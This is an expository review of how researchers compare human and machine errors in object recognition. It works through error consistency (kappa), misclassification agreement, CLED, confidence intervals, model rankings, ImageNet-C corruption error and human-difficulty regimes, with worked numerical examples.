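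The experimenters had chosen a prompt that worked well for all the chatbots. This makes sense because a clumsy prompt could hide an ability that a model has. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that the extra demands of a task can hide abilities in this way. But an experimenter who tries several prompts on the test pictures and keeps the best one gives the model several attempts at the test. Choosing the prompt on separate pictures avoids this problem.

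Chatbots can also give an answer that isn't on the list, or not reply at all. Ollikka and colleagues counted replies outside the two options as wrong, but left out a few pictures that Gemini's safety filter had blocked. In the 2018 experiments, people failed to click in time on about 2% of trials, and the researchers counted these as errors. Leaving out a model's missing answers but counting people's as errors gives the model an advantage. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on rotated objects, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, but someone guessing on 96 pictures could easily score that low.

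Gemini's near-human scores have several possible explanations. A chatbot receives the labels with the picture, so it may be able to use them to reinterpret the picture, as people can. It may also have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or even on these particular objects, since the 3D models were available online. The makers have published too little about the training for Ollikka and colleagues to tell which explanation is right. All of these chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current chatbots would do. Newer chatbots can also work through a problem at length before answering, so people who saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds are probably the wrong comparison for them.

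### Comparing people with one another

Testing people under the same conditions as a model helps researchers avoid expecting too much of the model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. People get three in ten answers wrong for rotated objects at 40 milliseconds, so a researcher who assumed they always recognise such objects would set the standard too high.

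We also can't judge how well a model agrees with people without knowing how well people agree with each other. Suppose a model's error consistency with people is 0.30 on pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin. Two people averaged only 0.33, so the model would agree with a person almost as well as another person does.

To get that figure, experimenters have to show several people the same pictures. In the 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues drew a different random selection for each person, so they could compare average accuracy but could not tell whether two people failed on the same pictures. For the 2021 paper, the researchers collected new answers for all 12 types of distortion and showed everyone in an experiment the same pictures. They could then put one person in the model's place and measure how well that person agreed with the others.

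Ollikka and colleagues couldn't compare individuals in this way because nobody saw an object in more than one pose. They combined the answers of three people at a time into one complete set, which gave four sets at 40 milliseconds. The agreement between two sets is therefore an average over several pairs of people, and it may hide large differences between the pairs.

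## How is agreement measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

Suppose a person and a model name the main object in the same 1,000 pictures. An experimenter marks each answer right or wrong and counts four kinds of picture:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 750 | 50 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 |

The person is right on 80% of the pictures and the model on 90%. On 800 pictures they are either both right or both wrong, so their observed agreement, p_obs, is 0.80. That sounds high, but two observers this accurate would agree on most pictures even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement to expect from unrelated errors, p_exp, is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

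p_exp = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

Error consistency (EC), usually written κ, is the excess over this figure divided by the largest excess that perfect agreement would give:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) ÷ (1 − p_exp) = 0.06 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.23

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. A negative κ means the observers tend to fail on different pictures. In the example, there were 50 pictures that both observers got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, there would have been about 20.

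The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement between two raters that dates from 1960 and is common in the social sciences. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether answers are right or wrong, so the number of categories doesn't enter the calculation. They took the idea of comparing single answers from David Green, who argued that perception research should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not just their average responses. The CIFAR-10 counts from Liu and colleagues' study give a κ of about 0.11 between a network and a person, and about 0.56 between two networks.

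### How accuracy limits the score

In the example, κ cannot reach 1. The person makes 200 errors and the model only 100, so at least 100 of the person's errors fall on pictures that the model gets right. The closest possible match is one in which the person also fails on all 100 of the model's errors. They would then agree on 900 pictures:

κ_max = (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.62

If they never failed on the same picture, κ would be about −0.15. The score of 0.23 is a little over a third of the highest score possible at these accuracies.

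The maximum possible κ falls as the two accuracies move apart. On the silhouettes in the 2020 experiments, people averaged 75% accuracy and the CNNs 54%, which caps κ at about 0.56. If a person scores 80% and a model 30%, κ cannot exceed 0.19. A low κ for a weak model may therefore reflect little more than the model's low accuracy.

Now suppose the model is right on all 1,000 pictures and the person is still right on 800. They agree on those 800, so p_obs is 0.80. p_exp is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0, which is also 0.80, so κ is 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is 0 whenever one observer is perfect and the other is not. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined.

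When two observers are equally accurate, κ can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only if both are right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues write that equal accuracies allow any value from −1 to 1, but two observers who are each right on 90% of the pictures cannot score below about −0.11. Geirhos and colleagues give limits that depend only on p_exp. For a p_exp of 0.74, these run from about −0.18 to 1, because two observers with equal accuracies of about 85% would have the same p_exp. A researcher needs both accuracies to find the cap of 0.62.

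### Agreement on the wrong answer

EC counts a picture as agreement whenever both observers are wrong, even if the person calls a bear a cat and the model calls it a book. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* introduced misclassification agreement (MA), which takes the wrong labels into account. The paper compares this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who get the same questions wrong may have found them hard, but if they also keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

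MA uses only the pictures that both observers got wrong, and applies Cohen's kappa to their labels:

MA = (p̃_o − p̃_e) ÷ (1 − p̃_e)

Here p̃_o is the share of those pictures to which both observers gave the same wrong label. The agreement expected by chance, p̃_e, is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two observers' frequencies for each label.

Suppose the person and the model gave the same wrong label on 20 of the 50 pictures they both got wrong, so p̃_o is 0.40. If each spread these answers evenly over 16 categories, p̃_e is 1/16 and MA is 0.36. But if both answered "dog" on 60% of these pictures and spread the rest evenly, p̃_e rises to about 0.37 and MA drops to about 0.05, because most of the matches would then come from a shared habit of answering "dog".

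MA is often imprecise because it discards so many pictures. With 50 shared errors, an MA of 0.36 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.51, even if the chance level is treated as known. MA can also be high because two observers confuse the same categories, without any closer match on individual pictures. For example, if both observers call every bear they misclassify a dog and every truck they misclassify a car, their MA is 1, even though the category alone determines each wrong answer.

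Class-level error divergence (CLED) measures such habits directly. For each true category i, a researcher takes all of an observer's errors and works out what share went to each wrong label, adding a small constant to each count so that no share is zero. This gives one distribution, π_i, for each observer. The two distributions are then compared using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when they are identical:

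CLED(A, B) = Σᵢ wᵢ × JSD(πᵢ for A, πᵢ for B)

The weight wᵢ is the number of errors that A and B made on category i. A lower class-level error distance (CLED) means more similar errors. The paper that introduced CLED converts it into a similarity score, 1 ÷ (1 + CLED).

Suppose a person misnames ten bears and a model misnames ten different bears. Each mistakes nine bears for dogs and one for an elephant. EC counts all 20 bears as disagreements. MA can't use any of them, because it only compares errors on images that both observers misname. CLED is 0 for bears, because both observers confuse them with the same animals equally often.

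CLED needs only each observer's confusion matrix, a table of how often pictures from each category received each label. Researchers can therefore compare observers who saw different pictures, or reuse old studies that published only these matrices. Xu and colleagues used CLED to compare people's errors under one kind of distortion with their errors under another. The published formula uses raw counts as weights, so the total grows with the number of errors, and it is unsafe to compare CLED values from test sets of very different sizes.

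*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* reports that both new scores correlate strongly with measures of internal similarity between systems, and that the correlation is stronger for MA than for the class-level score. Calculating those measures requires a system's internal activity or its probabilities. The human data record only the categories people chose, so this evidence applies only to comparisons between models.

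### A model that copies some of the answers

A κ of 0.23 has no obvious everyday meaning, so Klein and colleagues interpret it using a hypothetical model that sometimes copies a person. On each picture, with probability p_copy, the model gets the same result as the person, right or wrong. Otherwise it answers independently, with its own accuracy. A κ score can then be expressed as the amount of copying that would produce it.

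If the two observers are equally accurate, κ equals p_copy. If they are not,

κ = p_copy × f

f = (1 − h² − (1 − h)²) ÷ (1 − p_exp)

where h is the person's accuracy. In the example, h is 0.80, so f = 0.32 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.23. Dividing 0.23 by 1.23 gives a p_copy of about 0.19. The model's results look as if it had copied 19% of the person's and been right on 92% of the remaining pictures.

The original counts give the same figure more directly. The model is right on 94% of the pictures the person got right (750 of 800) and on 75% of those the person got wrong (150 of 200). In this scheme, p_copy always equals the difference between these two rates, which here is 19 percentage points.

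The copied share depends on who is assumed to be copying whom, so anyone who reports it has to specify the direction. If the person copied the model instead, the share would be 33%, because the person is right on 83% of the pictures the model got right and 50% of those it got wrong. The value of κ is 0.23 either way.

Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures on which people are right half the time. In that case f is 1, so κ equals the share of human results that a model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret, but accuracy still affects it. If people are right on 50% of the pictures and a model on 90%, κ cannot exceed 0.20, because the model makes too few errors to copy more than 20% of the human results.

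They also warn that when people's accuracy is not 50%, a model that is more accurate than people may seem less similar to them for that reason alone. In their formula, though, higher accuracy can push κ up or down. When people are right more than half the time, f rises with the model's accuracy, so a model that still copied 19% of the person's results but was right on 95% of the pictures would score 0.26 instead of 0.23. But the largest share it could copy falls from 50% at an accuracy of 90% to 25% at an accuracy of 95%.

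### How much the score varies by chance

With another 1,000 pictures of the same kind, κ would probably not be exactly 0.23. Klein and colleagues estimate this variation by bootstrapping. A program draws 1,000 pictures at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes κ for the new set and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the κ values form a 95% confidence interval.

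Before running an experiment, a researcher can use the copying model to simulate how widely the measured κ would vary. The researcher chooses the two accuracies and a true κ, then generates many sets of artificial answers and measures κ in each. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, where a trial is one answer to one picture. That width is roughly equal to the gap between people and models in the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

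A standard large-sample formula gives similar results. These are the approximate widths of the 95% interval for a κ of 0.5:

| Accuracy of both observers | 160 trials | 400 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

For the worked example, the formula gives an interval of about 0.16 to 0.30. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many trials. Intervals are widest at high accuracy because κ then depends on only a few errors.

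Near-perfect accuracy also biases the estimate. A model that is right 98% of the time makes no errors in about 13% of samples of 100 pictures, and every such sample gives a κ of 0 if the person makes any errors. These zeros pull the average below the true value. The same bias occurs when an observer is almost always wrong.

To check whether a measured κ could be due to chance, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of observers whose errors are unrelated, using accuracies consistent with the real data. They count how often the simulated κ is at least as far from 0 as the measured one. On 160 pictures, two unrelated observers with accuracies of 80% and 90% would usually score between about −0.14 and 0.14, so a single κ of 0.10 from a test that small is not evidence of shared errors.

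The 2020 paper contained a simulation of this kind and intervals for averages over groups of observers, but later studies often left them out. Klein and colleagues name the pose experiment by Ollikka and colleagues and the LAION-C study among those that report κ without confidence intervals.

### Ranking 52 models again

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 2021 experiments, which compared people with 52 models on 17 kinds of altered picture. Most kinds came in several severities, and each severity had 160 to 640 pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had scored each model by computing its κ with each person at each severity, then averaging over people, then severities, then kinds of alteration. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

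People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, which was the original study's main finding. The ranking of the models was less certain. A ViT trained with CLIP came first, but every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

Klein and colleagues measured the stability of the whole ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order between two rankings minus the share that change it. The average τ between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88. If a share x of the pairs keep their order, then x − (1 − x) = 0.88, so x is 0.94, not 0.88 as their July 2025 preprint states. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, of which about 80 would swap on average. The ranking separates strong from weak models fairly well, since most pairs are far apart, but it is a poor guide to which of two neighbours is more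 human-like.

Two models can differ in how consistent they are with people even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one model's interval runs from 0.25 to 0.35 and another's from 0.33 to 0.43. The difference of 0.08 is more than twice its standard error, which is about 0.036 if the two scores vary independently. The scores probably vary together, which would make the standard error smaller, because all the models are tested on the same pictures and compared with the same human answers. A resample with many pictures on which people's errors are unusual, for example, may lower both scores. Resampling the difference between the scores would account for this and might show that some models with neighbouring scores differ. The preprint cites earlier work on comparing kappas in this way, but its re-analysis relies on overlap.

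The intervals may also be too narrow because the procedure, as described, resamples only pictures, so they don't reflect how the results might change with new participants. Most experiments had only four people, so one unusual observer could shift all the scores.

A reliable gap between people and models may come partly from differences in accuracy, not only from different kinds of error. People's accuracies were closer to one another than to the models', which allows higher values of κ between people. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the conditions in which a model's accuracy was far from people's, but decided against it because scoring each model on a different set of conditions would have made comparisons between models unfair.

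The average also hides disagreement between the 17 rankings. The models' order on pictures with conflicting shape and texture was similar to their order on restyled pictures (a rank correlation of 0.72), but tended to reverse on low-contrast pictures (−0.45). A model's overall place therefore depends partly on which alterations the experimenters chose. The preprint reports that all the correlations between rankings are statistically significant, which cannot be right, since several are close to 0.

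### Brain-Score

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain. The behavioural part of its score includes κ from the same 2021 human data. For each condition, Brain-Score divides a model's κ by the κ between people, so 1 means the model agrees with a person as much as another person does.

Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them. Instead, they undid the division to recover each κ and used the copying model to generate artificial answers. Generating these answers also required each model's accuracy, which was not available, so they calculated the range of accuracies consistent with each κ and used the midpoint.

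Among the 30 models with the highest κ, a CLIP-trained ViT again came first. Any of the top ten could have been second. Assuming the lowest possible accuracy for each model gave narrower intervals, and Klein and colleagues describe their widths as a lower limit on the real widths.

These simulations used a separate set of generated model answers for each person. A real model gives one set of answers, which researchers compare with everyone's, so any chance peculiarity in it affects all the comparisons. Treating the comparisons as independent probably makes the intervals too narrow, in which case the order of the top models is even less certain. But the point about overlapping intervals still applies, and directly comparing two models' stored answers might settle their order.

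### How many pictures, and how hard?

Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer. At 2.2 seconds per trial, the pace of the 2018 experiments, that takes a person about 37 minutes, not counting breaks. In most of the 2021 experiments, each person completed that many trials, but they were spread across several severities, each with its own κ. The number of pictures used to calculate each κ determines the width of its interval.

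Even 1,000 trials are too few to separate closely matched models. Suppose two models have accuracies and κ values like those in the worked example, but their true κ values differ by 0.02. If the scores varied independently, a researcher would need roughly 27,000 pictures to distinguish that difference from chance. A paired comparison would probably need fewer, but how many fewer depends on how strongly the two scores vary together.

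They also suggest aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. This doesn't quite fit their other recommendation, that people should be right half the time. At 50% accuracy, κ equals the copied share, but participants may get discouraged if they misidentify half the pictures. Perception researchers often choose an intermediate level to keep participants motivated and still leave enough errors to analyse. At 75%, a researcher can still correct for f and report the copied share next to κ.

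An experimenter can choose pictures that suit people or one model, but can seldom find pictures on which people and dozens of models are similarly accurate. Klein and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal to rescale κ between its lowest and highest possible values. In the worked example, dividing 0.23 by the cap of 0.62 gives about 0.38. Rescaling makes pairs with unequal accuracies look more comparable, but it also magnifies the noise when the cap is very low.

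Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, also criticise EC for depending on accuracy, and propose a measure that uses more than right and wrong answers. They find the direction in a network's internal activity that best separates pictures of two categories, such as cats and dogs. Each picture's position along that direction shows how strongly the activity favours "cat" over "dog". They do the same for a second observer and correlate the two sets of positions. A picture just on the correct side of the boundary between the categories therefore counts differently from one far inside the correct side, while EC treats both as correct.

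Qian and colleagues tested the measure on recordings from two monkeys that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects. The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57, while the correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks averaged 0.29. The method needs recordings from inside the brain, which the experiments with human participants lack. It also assumes that the brain reads its own signals in the best linear way, so it measures what answers the activity could support rather than what the animal would answer.

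### What a high score does not prove

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. One reason why they are not sufficient is that some pictures are hard for almost any observer. Suppose that in 20% of a set of pictures the object is almost completely hidden, and that a person and a model are each right on 30% of those. On the other 80%, each is right 95% of the time. Within each group, their errors are unrelated. Over the whole set, both observers have an accuracy of 82%, they agree on 84% of the pictures, and p_exp is about 0.70:

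κ = (0.840 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.46

So κ is well above 0 even though the two observers share only a difficulty with hidden objects and might use quite different cues to recognise visible ones. Pooling mildly and heavily distorted pictures would also raise κ in this way, which is a good reason to compute it separately for each severity, as the 2021 study did.

The order of the pictures can also produce shared errors. If everyone sees them in the same order, tired participants will all do worse on the same last few pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a different random order for each participant.

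In the 2020 paper, a κ of zero implies that two observers do not use the same strategy. That is reasonable for networks that always give the same answer to the same picture, but people sometimes press the wrong button or look away. Because of these lapses, two people with identical strategies would still fail on some different pictures, which helps to keep the κ between people below 1.

MA can narrow down the explanations. A person and a model may both fail to recognize a hidden bear for different reasons, but if they repeatedly choose the same unlikely wrong label, they are probably responding to something similar in the picture. MA alone can't show what that is, so an experimenter has to change one cue and see whether both answers change, as Makino and colleagues did by blurring mammograms.

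## How should mild and severe perturbations be compared?

An experimenter sets a blur by its width in pixels and a contrast change by the percentage of contrast that remains. No formula converts one into the other, so we can't tell from the settings alone whether a 5-pixel blur is milder than a cut to 10% contrast. Some scales also run in opposite directions. In the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, a larger number meant more damage for the low-pass filter and less for the high-pass filter.

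Differences in difficulty can complicate any claim that a model is more human-like under one alteration than another. If a model's errors match people's under low contrast but not under blur, the model may use different visual cues from people, or the blurred pictures may have been harder to recognize.

### What an average hides

Many studies avoid the problem by averaging over severities. Suppose two models have these accuracies, in per cent, at five strengths of fog:

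| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 65 | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 |

Models A and B have the same average score, but A is the better choice where fog is usually light and B where it is usually heavy. The tie also depends on which fog strengths the experimenter picked. If a sixth, heavier fog were added in which A scores 10% and B 45%, B's average would be almost six points higher.

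Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found such a crossing in real models in *CNS-Bench*. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and trained small adjustments to the generator that let them gradually increase an effect, such as snow or a cartoon style. They tested more than 40 classifiers on eight styles and six kinds of weather. For the painting style, a standard ViT did better than the other architectures at low strengths and worse at high ones. For the cartoon style, the models ranked in the same order at every strength.

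They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier misclassifies it. Under snow, failures built up gradually. Under the cartoon style, most occurred at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A classifier that gives that answer has arguably described the picture correctly without identifying the object in it, but an average would only show that its accuracy fell.

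Increasing each alteration gradually still doesn't put different alterations on a common scale. A strength of 1.5 is a setting of the image generator, and an object in snow may not be as hard to recognise at that setting as a cartoon of it. Dünkel and colleagues ran a user study to check whether the pictures still showed the right category, and found that about 1% did not. They did not measure how well people recognised the objects at each strength.

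### AlexNet as the yardstick

ImageNet-C's corruption error measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended this to adjust for differences in difficulty between corruptions. They wrote that any baseline would work, even one that got every picture wrong, but the baseline determines how much each corruption counts.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's average error as 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. Corruption error is a network's error divided by AlexNet's, so cutting a network's error by ten percentage points lowers its corruption error by about 18 points for brightness but only 11 for impulse noise. This difference can change which network ranks higher. Suppose network P has an error of 35% for brightness and 75% for impulse noise, while network Q has 45% and 63%. Q has the lower average error,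 54% against 55%, but P has the lower average corruption error, 71.6% against 74.0%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] ÷ Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Relative error measures how much accuracy a network loses to a perturbation, rather than its total error on perturbed pictures. AlexNet already misclassifies 43.5% of clean pictures, so it loses only 13 points to brightness and 49 to impulse noise. Because each network's loss is divided by AlexNet's, a one-point loss to brightness counts almost four times as much as a one-point loss to impulse noise. A network can also improve on AlexNet in total error but do worse in relative error. From the published figures, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47% of JPEG-compressed pictures and AlexNet 61%. But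 ResNet-50 loses about 23 points to the compression and AlexNet only 17, so ResNet-50's relative error is about 133%.

Xu and colleagues object that using a reference model replaces one arbitrary scale with another, because the result reflects that model's weaknesses. Researchers still use reference models. Dünkel and colleagues, for example, report errors relative to AlexNet in their main summary table, although they advise against reducing robustness to a single score.

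### A scale of human difficulty

Xu and colleagues use people as the reference instead. They reanalysed human answers from the 2021 experiments, covering 65 conditions. A condition is one severity of one alteration, such as 10% contrast, and four people took part in each. They compared these answers with 28 human accuracies on unaltered pictures.

People did measurably worse than this baseline in 58 of the 65 conditions, but the test used to show this can't rank the conditions by difficulty. It gave the same p-value in 39 of them, because it gives that value whenever all four people score below all 28 clean results, no matter how far below.

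To measure the distance, the researchers first convert each accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a ÷ (1 − a))

Human accuracies on clean pictures cluster near 100%, and the logit transform spreads them into something closer to a bell curve. It also gives more weight to changes near 100%. A fall from 95% to 90% changes the logit by 0.75, while a fall from 55% to 50% changes it by only 0.20.

The difficulty score is an effect size called Glass's Δ:

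Δ = (mean logit for the altered pictures − mean logit for clean pictures) ÷ standard deviation of the clean logits

Suppose people average 95% on clean pictures and 75% on blurred ones, and the clean logits have a standard deviation of 0.5. The two logits are 2.94 and 1.10, so

Δ = (1.10 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5 ≈ −3.7

A more negative score means a harder condition. Glass's Δ divides by the spread of the clean results only. If it also used the spread in the altered condition, a condition where people differed widely would look easier than it was.

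In the real data, the clean logits have a mean of 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. These values give the following scores:

| Human accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|
| 85% | −1.4 |
| 75% | −3.7 |
| 50% | −7.6 |
| 25% | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −17.3 |

An accuracy of 75% scores about −3.7 with both baselines, but most accuracies would score differently with each. Scores from studies with different clean results are therefore not comparable. Within this study, every condition has the same baseline, so Δ is the mean logit on a different scale. It ranks the conditions in the same order as the mean logit and adds no information about why a picture is hard.

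### Four regimes

The researchers then grouped the conditions with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the scores as a blend of several bell curves and estimates each curve's centre, width and share of the data. More curves always fit better, so they used two standard criteria that penalise extra ones. Both favoured four, which Xu and colleagues call regimes:

- Reference: unaltered pictures and those with changes that people barely notice in their results.
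- Near-OOD: accuracy drops moderately.
- Far-OOD: accuracy falls further, and at different rates for different alterations.
- Extreme-OOD: people do no better than guessing.

The extreme regime consists of the 11 conditions in which human accuracy was not significantly above 1 in 16. They include 1% contrast, the strongest low-pass filter and the two strongest high-pass filters. Xu and colleagues exclude all 11 when they compare models with people, because there is no human pattern to match.

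The scale groups pictures that look very different. The fifth-strongest high-pass filter leaves faint edges and a medium low-pass filter leaves soft patches, but people found objects about equally hard to recognize in both. A moderate level of one of the "eidolon" distortions, which scramble a picture locally, was about as hard.

### How well people agree in each regime

Equally hard conditions can produce different errors, so Xu and colleagues measured error consistency (EC), which compares which pictures each observer gets right, and misclassification agreement (MA), which compares the wrong labels they give.

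In the near regime, EC between people was similar under most alterations, and MA was relatively high. The researchers suggest that mild damage often makes a picture resemble one particular other category, so several people make the same mistake. In the far regime, EC was lower and varied more, and MA fell faster, so more of the errors depended on the individual viewer. Both scores were lowest in the extreme regime, but guessing almost guarantees this, so it is not separate evidence that the regime exists.

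The two measures give different results at low contrast. Even at 5% contrast, people agreed closely on which pictures they could recognise, but hardly at all on what to call the others. Nearly invisible objects don't seem to lead people to any particular wrong answer.

The far-regime results also depend on which severity is used to represent each alteration. With all severities included, the paper reports that EC falls sharply for uniform noise and gradually for high-pass filters. With only one severity per regime, EC hardly changes for uniform noise, while high-pass filters show one of the largest falls.

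The researchers tested whether people's confusions depended more on difficulty or on the kind of alteration by comparing conditions with class-level error divergence (CLED), which uses each category's mix of wrong labels. Confusions were more similar between conditions in the same difficulty regime than between conditions in different regimes, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of −0.60. Grouping conditions by kind of alteration gave an effect size of only −0.16. Errors under two very different strengths of blur could be less similar than errors under mild blur and mild noise.

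Some of this similarity may come from the calculation. CLED usually adds 0.5 to the count for each of the 16 labels, which amounts to eight imaginary errors per category. In a condition with 160 pictures, four people give 40 answers per category, and at 80% accuracy eight are errors. The imaginary errors would then count as much as the real ones and make any two easy conditions look alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse errors may explain part of the similarity in the near regime.

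### The ranking changes with difficulty

Because people agree less as pictures get harder, the researchers, like Brain-Score, divide each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another:

ρ = model-human agreement ÷ human-human agreement

Agreement here is the mean of EC and MA. For each alteration in each regime, Xu and colleagues computed ρ for 31 models at one representative severity, then averaged the ρ values within each regime.

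In the near regime, VLMs and CNNs agreed with people more than ViTs did, even though the ViTs were typically more accurate than the CNNs on clean or barely altered pictures. In the far regime, VLMs and ViTs agreed with people about equally, and both did so more than CNNs. All these differences were significant at p < 0.01. The paper's introduction swaps the CNNs and the ViTs, but its abstract, results and discussion give the order reported here. Only VLMs did well in both regimes, and one of them, BLIP, was especially steady. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

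The researchers suggest that texture explains the change. Mild damage leaves both texture and shape in place, so a CNN that relies on texture may give the same answers as a person who relies on shape. Severe damage removes fine texture, and the CNN's answers differ from the person's. They did not test this by changing texture and shape separately.

The changing ranks might also come from accuracy. The regimes match conditions on how hard they are for people, but a model can be much better or worse than people in the same condition, and EC can't be high when two accuracies are far apart. These invented accuracies show the size of the effect:

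| Regime | Person | Model | Highest possible EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 75% | CNN, 80% | 0.86 |
| Near | 75% | ViT, 95% | 0.27 |
| Far | 40% | CNN, 10% | 0.29 |
| Far | 40% | ViT, 35% | 0.89 |

Accuracies like these could make CNNs rank higher in the near regime and ViTs in the far regime even if neither family had changed how it recognises objects. Dividing by human-human agreement does not correct for this. Accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because CNNs also had very low MA in the far regime, and MA compares only labels on pictures that both observers got wrong. Reporting EC next to its maximum for each pair would help separate the effect of accuracy from a change in how the models recognise objects.

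The models are also not all independent. Of the 13 CNNs, 12 come from three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), and the researchers found that CNNs of the same design align with people in similar ways. Treating them as 13 separate results makes the p-values too small. The nine "ViTs" include EfficientNet, which its designers presented as a convolutional network and which had more training data than most of the others.

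### Four people and a definition

The difficulty scores are rough because each condition had only four observers. If people vary as much on altered pictures as on clean ones, the average of four logits has a standard error of 0.14, or 0.5 on the Δ scale. A condition with a score of −3.7 could then easily have a true score anywhere from −4.7 to −2.7, which corresponds to human accuracies of about 70% to 80%. The scores are precise enough to distinguish mild blur from severe blur, but not to determine which regime a condition belongs to when it is near the boundary between two. Different people also took part in different experiments, so four observers who are worse than average at the task can make an alteration look harder than it is.

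The far regime has the least data. Xu and colleagues describe it as more diffuse than the other three regimes and attribute this to sparse sampling, since the original experimenters chose their severities for other purposes. Low agreement between people also makes ρ unstable there. An error of 0.03 in a model's agreement changes ρ by 0.075 if people's agreement is 0.40, but by 0.30 if it is 0.10.

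A separate problem is that defining OOD as difficulty for people doesn't capture how unfamiliar a picture is. A photograph turned on its side is an unusual sight, but rotations of 90 and 270 degrees were among the seven conditions in which people did not do measurably worse, so they hardly count as OOD under this definition. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless report that a 90-degree turn cut accuracy by 50% in networks with strong adversarial training. Conversely, a tiny, half-hidden zebra in an ordinary photograph may be hard for people without being unfamiliar. The scale is best read as a measure of human difficulty, which is what a fair comparison needs.

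The division into near and far regimes also applies only to the test that produced it, which showed images for 200 milliseconds. With unlimited viewing time, some far-regime conditions might move into the near regime.

### Severity as a continuous scale

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* uses visual change (Δv), Hu and colleagues' scale from 0 (no loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). A program computes Δv for each picture, so researchers can place a new picture on the scale without collecting human answers.

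They choose pictures and settings at random, calculate Δv for each altered picture and sort the results into 40 narrow bands. They then draw a smooth curve of accuracy against Δv that can only fall. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole range, with every degree of visual change counting equally. The number of pictures in each band affects the curve's precision but not the band's weight.

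ImageNet-C's five fixed severities leave much of this range empty. The researchers counted a band as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. Across the nine corruptions they checked, ImageNet-C's coverage ran from 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) to 59% (brightness). For Gaussian noise, it has almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5. These gaps affected the ranking of models. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 trained only on restyled pictures beat a version also trained on ordinary photographs, but it lost to that version over the full range.

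The human data came from 7,718 people recruited online, who gave about 70,000 answers to altered pictures and 50,000 to originals. The alterations were 14 kinds of noise, blur, colour change and the like. Two scores compare a model's curve with the human one:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead ÷ area under the human curve)

MRSI = area by which the model leads ÷ area under the model's curve

HMRI, the human-relative model robustness index, is 1 if the model is at least as good as people at every degree of change. MRSI, the model robustness superiority index, is above 0 if the model beats people at any degree. Suppose people are right on 90% of pictures in the milder half of the range and 50% in the harder half, while a model scores 80% and 60%, so both average 70%. Each leads by 10 points over half the range, which averages 0.05 over the whole range. HMRI is therefore 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.70,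 or 0.93, and MRSI is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or 0.07. Together, the two scores show that people and the model each do better over part of the range, which can't be seen from their equal averages.

None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range. Under median blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy, with an HMRI of 0.64 and an MRSI of 0. These figures imply that people averaged about 84%. Under Gaussian noise, though, the best three models were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85. The paper calls vision transformers the most promising architecture, although one of those three models was a ConvNeXt, which is a CNN.

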